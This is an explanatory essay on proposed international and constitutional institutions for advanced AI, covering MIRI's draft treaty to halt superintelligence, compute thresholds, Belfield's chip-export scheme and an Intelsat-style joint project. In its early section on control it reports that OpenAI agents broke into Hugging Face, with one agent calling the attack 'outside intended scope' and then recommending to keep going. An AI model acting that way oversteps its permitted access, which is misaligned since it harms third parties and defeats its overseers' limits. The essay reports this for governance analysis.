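# Building international and constitutional institutions for advanced AI before alignment is solved: proposals and obstacles

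## What the institutions would decide, and why some want them before alignment is solved

Institutions for advanced AI are the bodies, treaties and rules through which people would decide who may build the most capable AI systems, who may direct them, and within what limits. A few already exist, including national regulators and a scientific panel at the United Nations. The more ambitious ones are still proposals, such as an inspectorate with the powers of a nuclear watchdog, a treaty against building certain systems, and a laboratory that several governments would run together. Research on *alignment*, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, has not yet produced dependable methods. Some supporters of these institutions would finish that research first, while others think the institutions are needed before it is finished.

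### Two questions about control

The essay *Alignment is not enough* imagines a technology company, Onus, that announces an AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Onus also has a certificate, backed by proofs, extensive testing and study of the system's inner workings, that the AI will do what Onus intends without side effects that would surprise Onus. The certificate doesn't establish whether Onus alone should direct the AI, how to settle a conflict over control, or what would keep Onus and its competitors from racing each other.

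Now suppose a treaty has put the same system under an elected international council, with fair voting rules and strict limits on what the council may order, but nobody can produce the certificate. Everyone knows who the directors are, but their orders may have no reliable effect. OpenAI likewise had undisputed authority over its own AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) draws on the evaluator METR's investigation of that attack. One agent's output described the attack as "outside intended scope" and then recommended continuing, because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same.

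If alignment research succeeded, the question of who directs the AI would become more pressing. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a fully aligned system pursues human goals, so it will work towards bad outcomes if the humans in charge have careless or malicious ones. The paper also warns that such a system would concentrate power to an unparalleled degree, and doubts that any human deserves that much trust. *AGI and World Government*, from the research group Forethought, says the first project to reach human-level AI might grow into a de facto world government if AI systems that do AI research set off a rapid enough rise in capability (an "intelligence explosion"). Forethought treats this as one possibility among several, another being that competitors soon catch up and little changes.

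The two questions are easiest to separate when alignment means only that a system does what its directors intend, but they overlap once somebody has to specify what "people" want. Großmann uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of what an AI might follow: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. These differ from one another and from person to person, so an engineer who trains a system on "human values" has already chosen whose values count. Gabriel and Keeling would align AI with principles that emerge from a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct value system, but notes that it moves the difficulty to defining a fair process, which is institutional work. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further and treats alignment as a governance question throughout: whether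 a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

### Terms

*Technical alignment*, in that narrow sense, is research on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals and respect the limits their developers intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Other definitions refer to economically useful work, and a few writers hold that AGI has already arrived. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, "perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice", as Rendall and colleagues put it.

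*Compute* is the hardware that trains and runs AI, or the amount of calculation it performs. This calculation is measured in *FLOP*; one FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Belfield thought another jump of that size was possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses.

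Designers of institutions are interested in compute because a developer can tell officials how much a training run will use before it starts. Governments often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Several governments therefore tied extra scrutiny to a compute threshold, and when Belfield wrote, 10²⁶ FLOP was emerging as the standard.

A *constitutional rule* determines who may make decisions, by what procedure and within what limits, and is harder to change than an ordinary rule. For example, a clause might give one council the sole right to approve large training runs and be amendable only by a three-quarters vote. A *model specification* is a developer's written statement of how its AI should behave. Some companies call theirs a constitution, which can be confusing because the document guides the AI, and the company can rewrite it at any time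 unless another rule prevents this. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares constitutional limits to *corrigibility*, the property of an AI that cooperates with correction and shutdown. In both cases, a powerful agent accepts that others can narrow or revoke its mandate.

### The US government's use of "super intelligence"

In the United States, the term "super intelligence" now has a much wider official meaning. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to the law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged and adopts the definition of AI already in federal law. That definition covers any machine-based system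 that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, so it would include a program that recommends films. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was given 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Usage has since split. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on federal websites in December. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use SI only for frontier language models at or near the level the word normally implies. The difference matters to anyone drafting an agreement, because a ban on superintelligence in the usual sense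 would stop systems that far outstrip people, but under the federal definition it would also reach ordinary prediction software.

### Three views on what should come first

Those who put alignment first argue that no institution could restrain a hostile superintelligence once it existed, so the protection has to be built into the system from the start. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) attributes the field's focus on a technical solution to the belief that such a system would be unstoppable. In a passage Großmann quotes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, therefore calls for all AI development to stop until researchers have solved alignment. A worldwide stop would itself require an agreement between states.

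Some want institutions in place before alignment is solved because they take so long to build. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, a literature review for the Institute for Law and AI, describe how slowly the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, gained its powers. It opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons after the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. Belfield expected the AI equivalents to take "years or decades". If AGI arrives sooner, there may be no body with a settled right to restrain whoever holds it. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, also warns that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it only after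 the chance to act has passed. Casper, in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, is suspicious of leading companies' motives. They present catastrophic risk mainly as a problem of technical alignment, and meeting the objectives they set could bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions.

A third group would work on alignment and institutions together, because each fails without the other. Großmann argues that technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures and cannot replace them, because systems that are individually well aligned can still cause harm through competition and feedback among machines, people and institutions. One reader, replying to *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, wrote that either people never build superintelligence, or they need both adequate safety practices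 and a way to ensure that developers follow them. Working on both at once need not mean settling every rule now. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, quotes Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who want governments to prepare for important decisions without betting on uncertain predictions of how AI will develop.

### Seven things an international body could do

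Calls for new international AI bodies multiplied in 2023. Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals and 35 commonly invoked precedents, and sorted them into seven models by function. Their survey is now dated, but its list of functions is still a useful set of options.

| Model and function | Precedent | A proposal for AI | An objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scientific consensus:** give states a common base of facts | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | A Commission on Frontier AI | Almost two decades of joint assessments preceded the climate panel, and researchers often lack access to data on digital technologies |
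| **Political consensus and norms:** help states agree on a response | G7, G20, OECD | An International AI Organisation in a neutral host country | A broad membership may agree only on a weak minimum |
| **Coordination of policy:** align national rules | International Civil Aviation Organization | A body that certifies each country's oversight, with trade barriers against countries that fail | Standards may lag behind the technology |
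| **Enforcement:** prevent dangerous development or use | IAEA | An agency that inspects AI systems and large data centres | Inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems as they do nuclear material |
| **Stabilisation and emergency response:** warn of incidents and coordinate the reaction | Financial Stability Board | A Geotechnology Stability Board | Countermeasures may come too late once a dangerous system is in use |
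| **Joint research:** pool money and talent | CERN, the European physics laboratory | A consortium that runs the world's only advanced AI facility | Models may leak, and companies may lose their safety researchers |
| **Distribution of benefits:** give poorer states access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | A Frontier AI Collaborative that acquires or develops AI for wider use | Wider access may spread dangerous capabilities |

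The proposed institutions differ in how much they would determine who directs the AI. A scientific panel, such as the one the UN now has, informs governments and leaves every decision to them. An inspectorate restricts what developers may do but leaves them in charge of their own systems. A joint international project with a monopoly would direct the AI itself, and its voting rules would determine who controls the technology. The idea goes back to the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international authority a monopoly over nuclear activities. Daniel Dewey, who suggested an AI version, conceded that it might be politically intractable.

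In their review, Maas and Villalobos distinguished five approaches, of which creating new bodies on old models was only one. A country can rely on the effects its own laws have abroad, as the United States does with export controls on chips. States can also apply existing international law to AI, adapt existing organisations, or invent institutions without precedent. Maas and Villalobos cautioned that states had come to prefer extending old norms and organisations over founding new ones. American policy in 2026 fits that caution. Six days before the executive order on terminology, Kratsios argued at the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation.

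The review left several design questions open, even for a coalition determined to found a new body. Its members would have to decide whether one organisation should do everything or coordinate the work of many, whether an informal club is enough to begin with, whether to make decisions by consensus or simple majority, and how the mandate should change as the technology does.

### Belfield's four linked institutions

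Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, combined several of these functions into one scheme, which states and companies would join to get access to the advanced chips that large training runs need.

The scheme begins with domestic regulation. A company planning a training run above the compute threshold would have to notify its government, protect the model against theft and, in later years, submit a risk assessment or seek approval. Large data centres would report how customers use their chips, and independent evaluators would test a system before release. A company that refused these terms could not acquire enough advanced chips to train a frontier model.

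An International AI Agency would harmonise the national regimes. Belfield copied its three tasks from the IAEA: developing safeguard standards, monitoring compliance, and promoting research and access to the benefits. The agency would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes and the series of international AI summits, both already under way in 2024. It would begin with undemanding checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and would send inspectors into data centres only much later.

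The pressure to join would come from a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips only to states that comply with the agency's safeguards, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts exports of nuclear material. Belfield argues that this could work because chips go out of date within months or years, so a state cannot escape the rule by stockpiling, and because very few firms make them. Many steps in the supply chain have between one and three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list. The agreement would also not affect most of the industry, since these chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips.

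The fourth institution is a US-led project in which allied governments and companies would share the cost of frontier training runs. People often call it a "CERN for AI", but Belfield thought the F-35 fighter programme was a closer match, because frontier AI has military uses and the F-35's partner countries received different levels of access depending on how much they paid. Belfield compared the allied project with a private one and a purely national one on seven properties. The allied project ranked first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resisting misuse, second to the national project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, and the high marks for peacefulness and avoiding rivalry are the easiest to dispute because the project would exclude China.

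Belfield acknowledges that export limits encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and training methods that need less compute. Excluded states may also resent being denied technology that others are allowed, a complaint critics also make about the NPT. China could see the arrangement as hostile, although Belfield replies that existing export controls already cut China off and that the agreement would at least offer it a way back in.

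A more basic assumption is that additional compute will remain a main source of AI progress. If algorithms improved enough, or if developers learned to spread training over many small sites, controlling chips would be much less effective. The political basis has already changed, since Belfield built partly on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

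### The work in order

A government or coalition that wanted any of these institutions would first have to choose a design, such as a prohibition, a shared project, or a slowdown in which rivals inspect each other. It would then need written limits on the people in charge, because a treaty body that controlled a superintelligence could abuse it as readily as a company could. Who writes those limits, and what part the public plays in writing them, will affect whether outsiders accept them. The parties would also need ways to check that others comply. The sponsors would then have to persuade rival states to join and stay, and bind the companies that own the systems and the data centres. All of this takes money, talent and political attention that could go to alignment research, so they would also have to decide how much effort to give to each.

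## Drafting an agreement to stop the development of superintelligence

The most detailed draft of a prohibition is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contains fifteen treaty articles and lists precedents for them. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing AI. Scher and colleagues prefer this to licensing because nobody, including any regulator who would have to approve a superintelligence, knows how to align one. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

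### The prohibition and the training thresholds

Under the first article, each member would promise not to develop superintelligence, to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so, and to forbid work that materially advances towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a system against that definition, but the draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its numerical limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, then, enforcement would depend mainly on those limits.

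Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a finished system can do, but settled for limiting training compute. Developers could train freely up to 10²² FLOP. For a larger run, their government would have to notify the treaty's technical body in advance and give the body's staff the code and supervised access to the data. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, with exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

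A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP would apply to *post-training*, which is further training after a model's initial training. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them. Governments can't stop people from running the published models, but they could stop anyone from improving them much.

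Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the existing frontier, to leave a margin for better algorithms. GPT-4 used about twenty times the permitted amount of compute, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, used three times as much as permitted. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also cut existing capacity, by making the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. They call their figures best guesses, which negotiators could change.

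To enforce the limits, the agreement would give members 120 days to register every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and to place it in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a well-funded university laboratory might have a cluster of that size. Owners would keep their chips, but they might have to move a small cluster to a larger data centre and use it remotely. Members could still buy AI chips under supervision, but sellers would normally have to refuse non-members.

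The 120-day deadline looks hard to meet even by the draft's timetable. According to an appendix, authorities would be monitoring clusters with more than 10,000 chips on day 1 and those with more than 100 chips by day 100, but would have two years to find the rest.

### What sixteen chips can do

The limit on unregistered clusters is meant to make a prohibited training run impractically slow. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. If 40% of that capacity is used, sixteen H100s deliver about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and take about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times because they assume 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed, and 50% use of capacity. Both calculations assume that the chips run without interruption and that the owner has no second hidden cluster to share the work.

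| Size of training run | 16 chips, 16-bit, 40% useful | 16 chips, 8-bit, 50% useful | 100,000 chips, 8-bit, 50% useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | 18 days | 7 days | under 2 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training ceiling) | 6 months | 73 days | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (training ceiling) | 5 years | 2 years | under 3 hours |

Someone with sixteen unregistered chips could therefore pass the monitoring threshold unnoticed within weeks but would need years to reach the ceiling. A large data centre could reach the ceiling in an afternoon, so the treaty would also depend on inspectors who can tell what registered chips are doing.

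Better algorithms weaken both limits. Suppose a discovery lets developers get the same capability from a tenth of the compute. A system that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train now takes 10²³, so sixteen chips can train it in six months instead of five years. Training it in a registered data centre is also no longer illegal and needs only the inspectors' approval. To restore the original protection, the members would have to lower the training ceiling to 10²³ FLOP and the cluster limit to 1.6 chips.

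Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate, a fifth of one H100 would be equivalent to the treaty's sixteen-chip limit. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by then the treaty would have to cover some home computers.

### Limits on research

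For this reason the draft restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many sites, more efficient AI chips, and advances in chip manufacturing. A division of the technical body would sort this work into research that governments must monitor and research that they must ban. Members could not permit anyone to fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

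Besides the steady threefold gain, progress sometimes comes in jumps that give inspectors little warning. The *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs few specialised chips, in which case controls on chips would achieve little.

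Governments that joined would have to punish people for pursuing certain ideas, and many scientists would see that as an attack on free inquiry. One worrying precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen had worked it out. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have tested it. A gentler precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists themselves agreed not to perform certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

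Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that capability comes from both compute and algorithms, so limiting only one lets progress continue through the other. Without research limits, they say, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which might be impossible and which they consider morally undesirable. They hope the restrictions would have a negligible effect outside AI, but concede that they may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

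The arithmetic supports Scher and colleagues on the need for some limit, at least if the halt is to last more than a few years, but it doesn't show that officials could keep the limit narrow. A more efficient way to train a medical model may work just as well for a general one, and the officials who draw the line between the two could also move it. Enforcement would also be uneven. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview and track. They admit that a project to develop a new approach to AI would be harder to detect, since it might need only a handful of researchers with common hardware.

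### An Executive Council of two

At first, the Executive Council would have two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. It would set policy and the budget, approve inspections of suspected sites, and appoint the director-general of the Coalition Technical Body. That body would track chips, keep the list of approved techniques, test new models and propose changes to the thresholds. Either Council member could veto the Technical Body's decisions. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

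Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where power over AI lies, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They also see the consensus rule as protection against pressure to relax the thresholds. But either government can also veto tighter thresholds, and fixed thresholds become more permissive as algorithms improve, so either could weaken the treaty by refusing to update it.

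Either government could also block a short-notice inspection on its own territory. To partly make up for this, the technical body would share everything it learned with both governments, and each would run its own intelligence effort to check on the other.

The remaining members would have no vote. The Council could invite some of them to its discussions, and any member could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore these. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave them much more say. Every member state would have voted in a conference, and a council of fifteen would have had five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. A majority of that council could have sent inspectors to China or the United States against that country's wishes. The newer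 draft is probably easier for the two leading powers to accept and harder for other countries, since two governments could rewrite the obligations of all the others.

### Force, amendment and withdrawal

If someone tried to build superintelligence anyway, any member could take what the draft calls *protective actions*. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. It would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, keep harm to civilians as low as practicable, and not use the operation to annex territory or change the regime. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action.

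Most arms-control treaties don't state such threats explicitly. Scher and colleagues do because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences, and because a written rule can restrain abuse. Their precedents include Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

Those cases show that states already do such things, but they are weaker evidence that a treaty clause would keep a strike from starting a war. The clause extends to countries that never joined the treaty, which have made no promise about retaliation. A member could also act on its own interpretation of "credible evidence" before the Council had reviewed anything.

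The treaty would have no end date. The two Council members could amend any article by agreement, and all members would meet every three years to review how the treaty was working. A state could leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same formula, but with 90 days' notice.

During those 12 months the departing state would have to remove or disable its registered chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment, and it would still be subject to protective actions afterwards. The United States or China would have to dismantle much of a national industry before leaving, and a government that had decided to race for superintelligence would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. North Korea left the NPT, and sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme.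 Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let China and the United States permanently disable each other's chips, but leave them out of the agreement.

### What carries over from nuclear and chemical weapons

The draft takes its basic bargain from the NPT. Members may use the technology for approved purposes if they accept inspection, while suppliers withhold sensitive materials from states outside the arrangement. The draft models its short-notice inspections and its process for settling accusations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but gives an accused state five days to respond instead of ten. Members of the convention have declared 97 chemical weapons production sites, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them, which shows that governments will declare dangerous facilities and let outsiders watch their destruction.

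Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China disputes its status. Scher and colleagues suggest including Taiwan through an arrangement like the one used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it accepts these inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Many of them stress the differences between the two technologies. A nuclear weapon is a specific military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology that private companies develop and sell. Software is easier to hide and copy than uranium, and it changes faster than institutions usually do. Chips are physical, but they emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them. Once someone publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it,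 and nuclear technology has no direct equivalent.

The compute needed to build a dangerous AI system falls as algorithms improve, so a limit that is adequate when countries sign an agreement may be too high by the first review conference. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can use much the same figure for decades, because the amount of fissile material needed for a bomb depends largely on physics.

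An AI ban would also have to be more effective than the NPT. Scholars generally credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea left to do so. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a single such failure could lead to human extinction. The first article of their draft agreement therefore goes further than the NPT's and obliges members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from developing superintelligence.

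The politics of the two periods also differ. After Hiroshima, nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do, whereas governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Boudreaux, one of the scholars in Hatz's review, argues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for international control because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop further proliferation. On this reading, a treaty to halt AI requires a common fear that the leading powers do not yet have.

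One scholar in the review, Baker, is less doubtful and argues that verifying an AI treaty could be about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones, as long as inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance. Hatz concludes that the nuclear comparison is useful even where it fails, because it shows which arrangements are unlikely to work and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is a sensible reason to study nuclear history, but it gives little support for assuming that an AI treaty would work because the NPT did.

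### The 2023 compute cap and the campaigns for a ban

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP before MIRI's draft did, calling it a "Moratorium Threshold", with regulation beginning at 10²¹ FLOP. That treaty was stricter in one respect, since it banned possessing and using systems above the cap as well as developing them. It would have required deleting GPT-4, which MIRI's draft would let people keep running.

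In most other respects the 2023 text was looser. It placed no restrictions on research, let members leave on six months' notice, and left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. Miotti expected algorithms to improve and provided for yearly meetings in Geneva to revise the thresholds. If the estimate of threefold annual improvement is right, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2025 allowed about as much capability as a cap of 10²⁵ would have two years earlier.

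Miotti now leads ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that no country has an interest in a technology that could overpower its own security forces. Miotti proposes that the United States first ban superintelligence at home and then seek an agreement with other countries. Members of the agreement could respond to violations with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Like Belfield, Miotti relies on the small number of chip suppliers to make the rules enforceable, and adds that satellites can see large data centres. However, the necessary hardware might become too small to monitor within a few years.

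Miotti replies to those who call the idea unrealistic that people once said the same of nuclear non-proliferation, and that no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. The NPT can't account for all of that record, since it entered into force only in 1970. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, former defence secretary Des Browne also supports a ban but attributes the avoidance of nuclear disaster to a mixture of statecraft and luck. He wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence domestically and then assemble a coalition of states.

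Demands for a full stop go back at least to March 2023. An open letter that month asked laboratories to pause the largest training runs for six months, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, wrote in TIME that it asked for too little. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action*. Signatories ranged from Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

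By September 2026 the campaign had reached legislatures, with bills in both the United States and Britain, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, but it was unlikely to pass in the Congress of the time.

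These proposals differ in what they would ban. According to its sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which most researchers would call AGI. MIRI's definition requires that a system be able to destroy humanity. A treaty would need a single definition, and the choice would determine whether it stopped a few future systems or some that companies may already have.

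### The path to adoption and the costs

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign their draft as it stands. They sketch a gradual route, which they describe as a hypothetical scenario:

1. China and the United States make a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems, and warn each other of major training runs.
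3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect and other countries join.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and concentration of power.
6. The world develops superintelligence with the solutions they have found.

The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never came, but this route could be slow. The START treaty on nuclear arsenals took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall almost 20,000-fold in that time. The earlier version of the treaty advised against beginning with smaller steps because its drafters thought the situation was already out of control.

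The draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to do much harm or much AI research just by running. If governments delay until models can do either, they will also have to control how people use them, and Scher and colleagues expect those controls to be more invasive than controls on training. Miotti recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks.

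Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of a halt. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor data centres and researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. They suggest safeguards such as multilateral control and narrowly defined powers, but apart from the provisions for whistleblowers, the articles do little to protect citizens from their own governments.

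When the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated that the political will for such an agreement did not exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. They still believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, doubts that a ban could end the way its supporters intend. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he argues that nobody can prove superintelligence is safe without first building it, so a ban that lasts until someone has proof implies an official place to build it, under governments that already command armies and police. Ball calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". Scher and colleagues hope that research during the halt would supply much of the evidence, but their possible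 conditions for lifting the halt include a globally monitored development project, and their articles do not settle who would run that project.

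## Designing a shared international project, with votes and vetoes

A halt like the one MIRI proposes might end with governments building superintelligence themselves, and someone would then have to decide which governments take part and how they vote. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) answers this in unusual detail, with percentages and a plain-English draft treaty. The United States and eight allies would found one organisation to build AGI and then superintelligence, and members would give up frontier development outside it. The note sets a high bar for AGI, defining it as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The author expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue the research. The author still sees value in working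 out a good design in advance, in case a sudden change in political mood leads governments to set up such a project quickly.

### How Intelsat shared control of satellites

The model for the project is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the money and technology to build it alone, but chose to work with partners because it wanted a quick success in the space race and goodwill in developing countries. The likely alternative was a network owned by the telephone company AT&T, which would have served mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the system with other nations, and in 1964 the United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement. American officials kept the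 UN and developing countries out of the talks, partly because they expected them to want one vote per country.

Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), members owned the satellites and voted in proportion to the money they put in. The United States began with 61% of the votes, Britain with 8.4%, and France and West Germany with 6.1% each. Later members could take at most 17% between them, which would shrink every original share in proportion and leave the United States with 50.6%.

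A simple majority was enough for most questions. On fourteen matters, including the budget and the type of satellite, a proposal needed support worth at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's own vote. The United States therefore had a veto on these matters but couldn't decide them alone. For some of them, such as contracts and launches, the margin fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans couldn't block a decision for ever. In practice, as Forethought notes, members made most decisions unanimously.

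In return for American control at the start, the allies got a promise to renegotiate. The parties aimed to have permanent terms by January 1970, but the interim agreement stayed in force until the permanent one replaced it in February 1973. Under the permanent terms, set out in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, however heavily that governor's country used the satellites. A substantive decision required either two thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. Because of the second route, the United States could no longer veto a decision alone. COMSAT also lost the management of the system. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. By then it faced competition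 from other satellites and from fibre-optic cables, and Washington no longer had a Cold War reason to support it.

### Members, shares and obligations

Forethought proposes nine founding countries for the AGI project. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already have arrangements for sharing secrets. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because the chip industry depends on them. Forethought concedes that this group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

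| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally and half by population | Unclear for countries that haven't joined |
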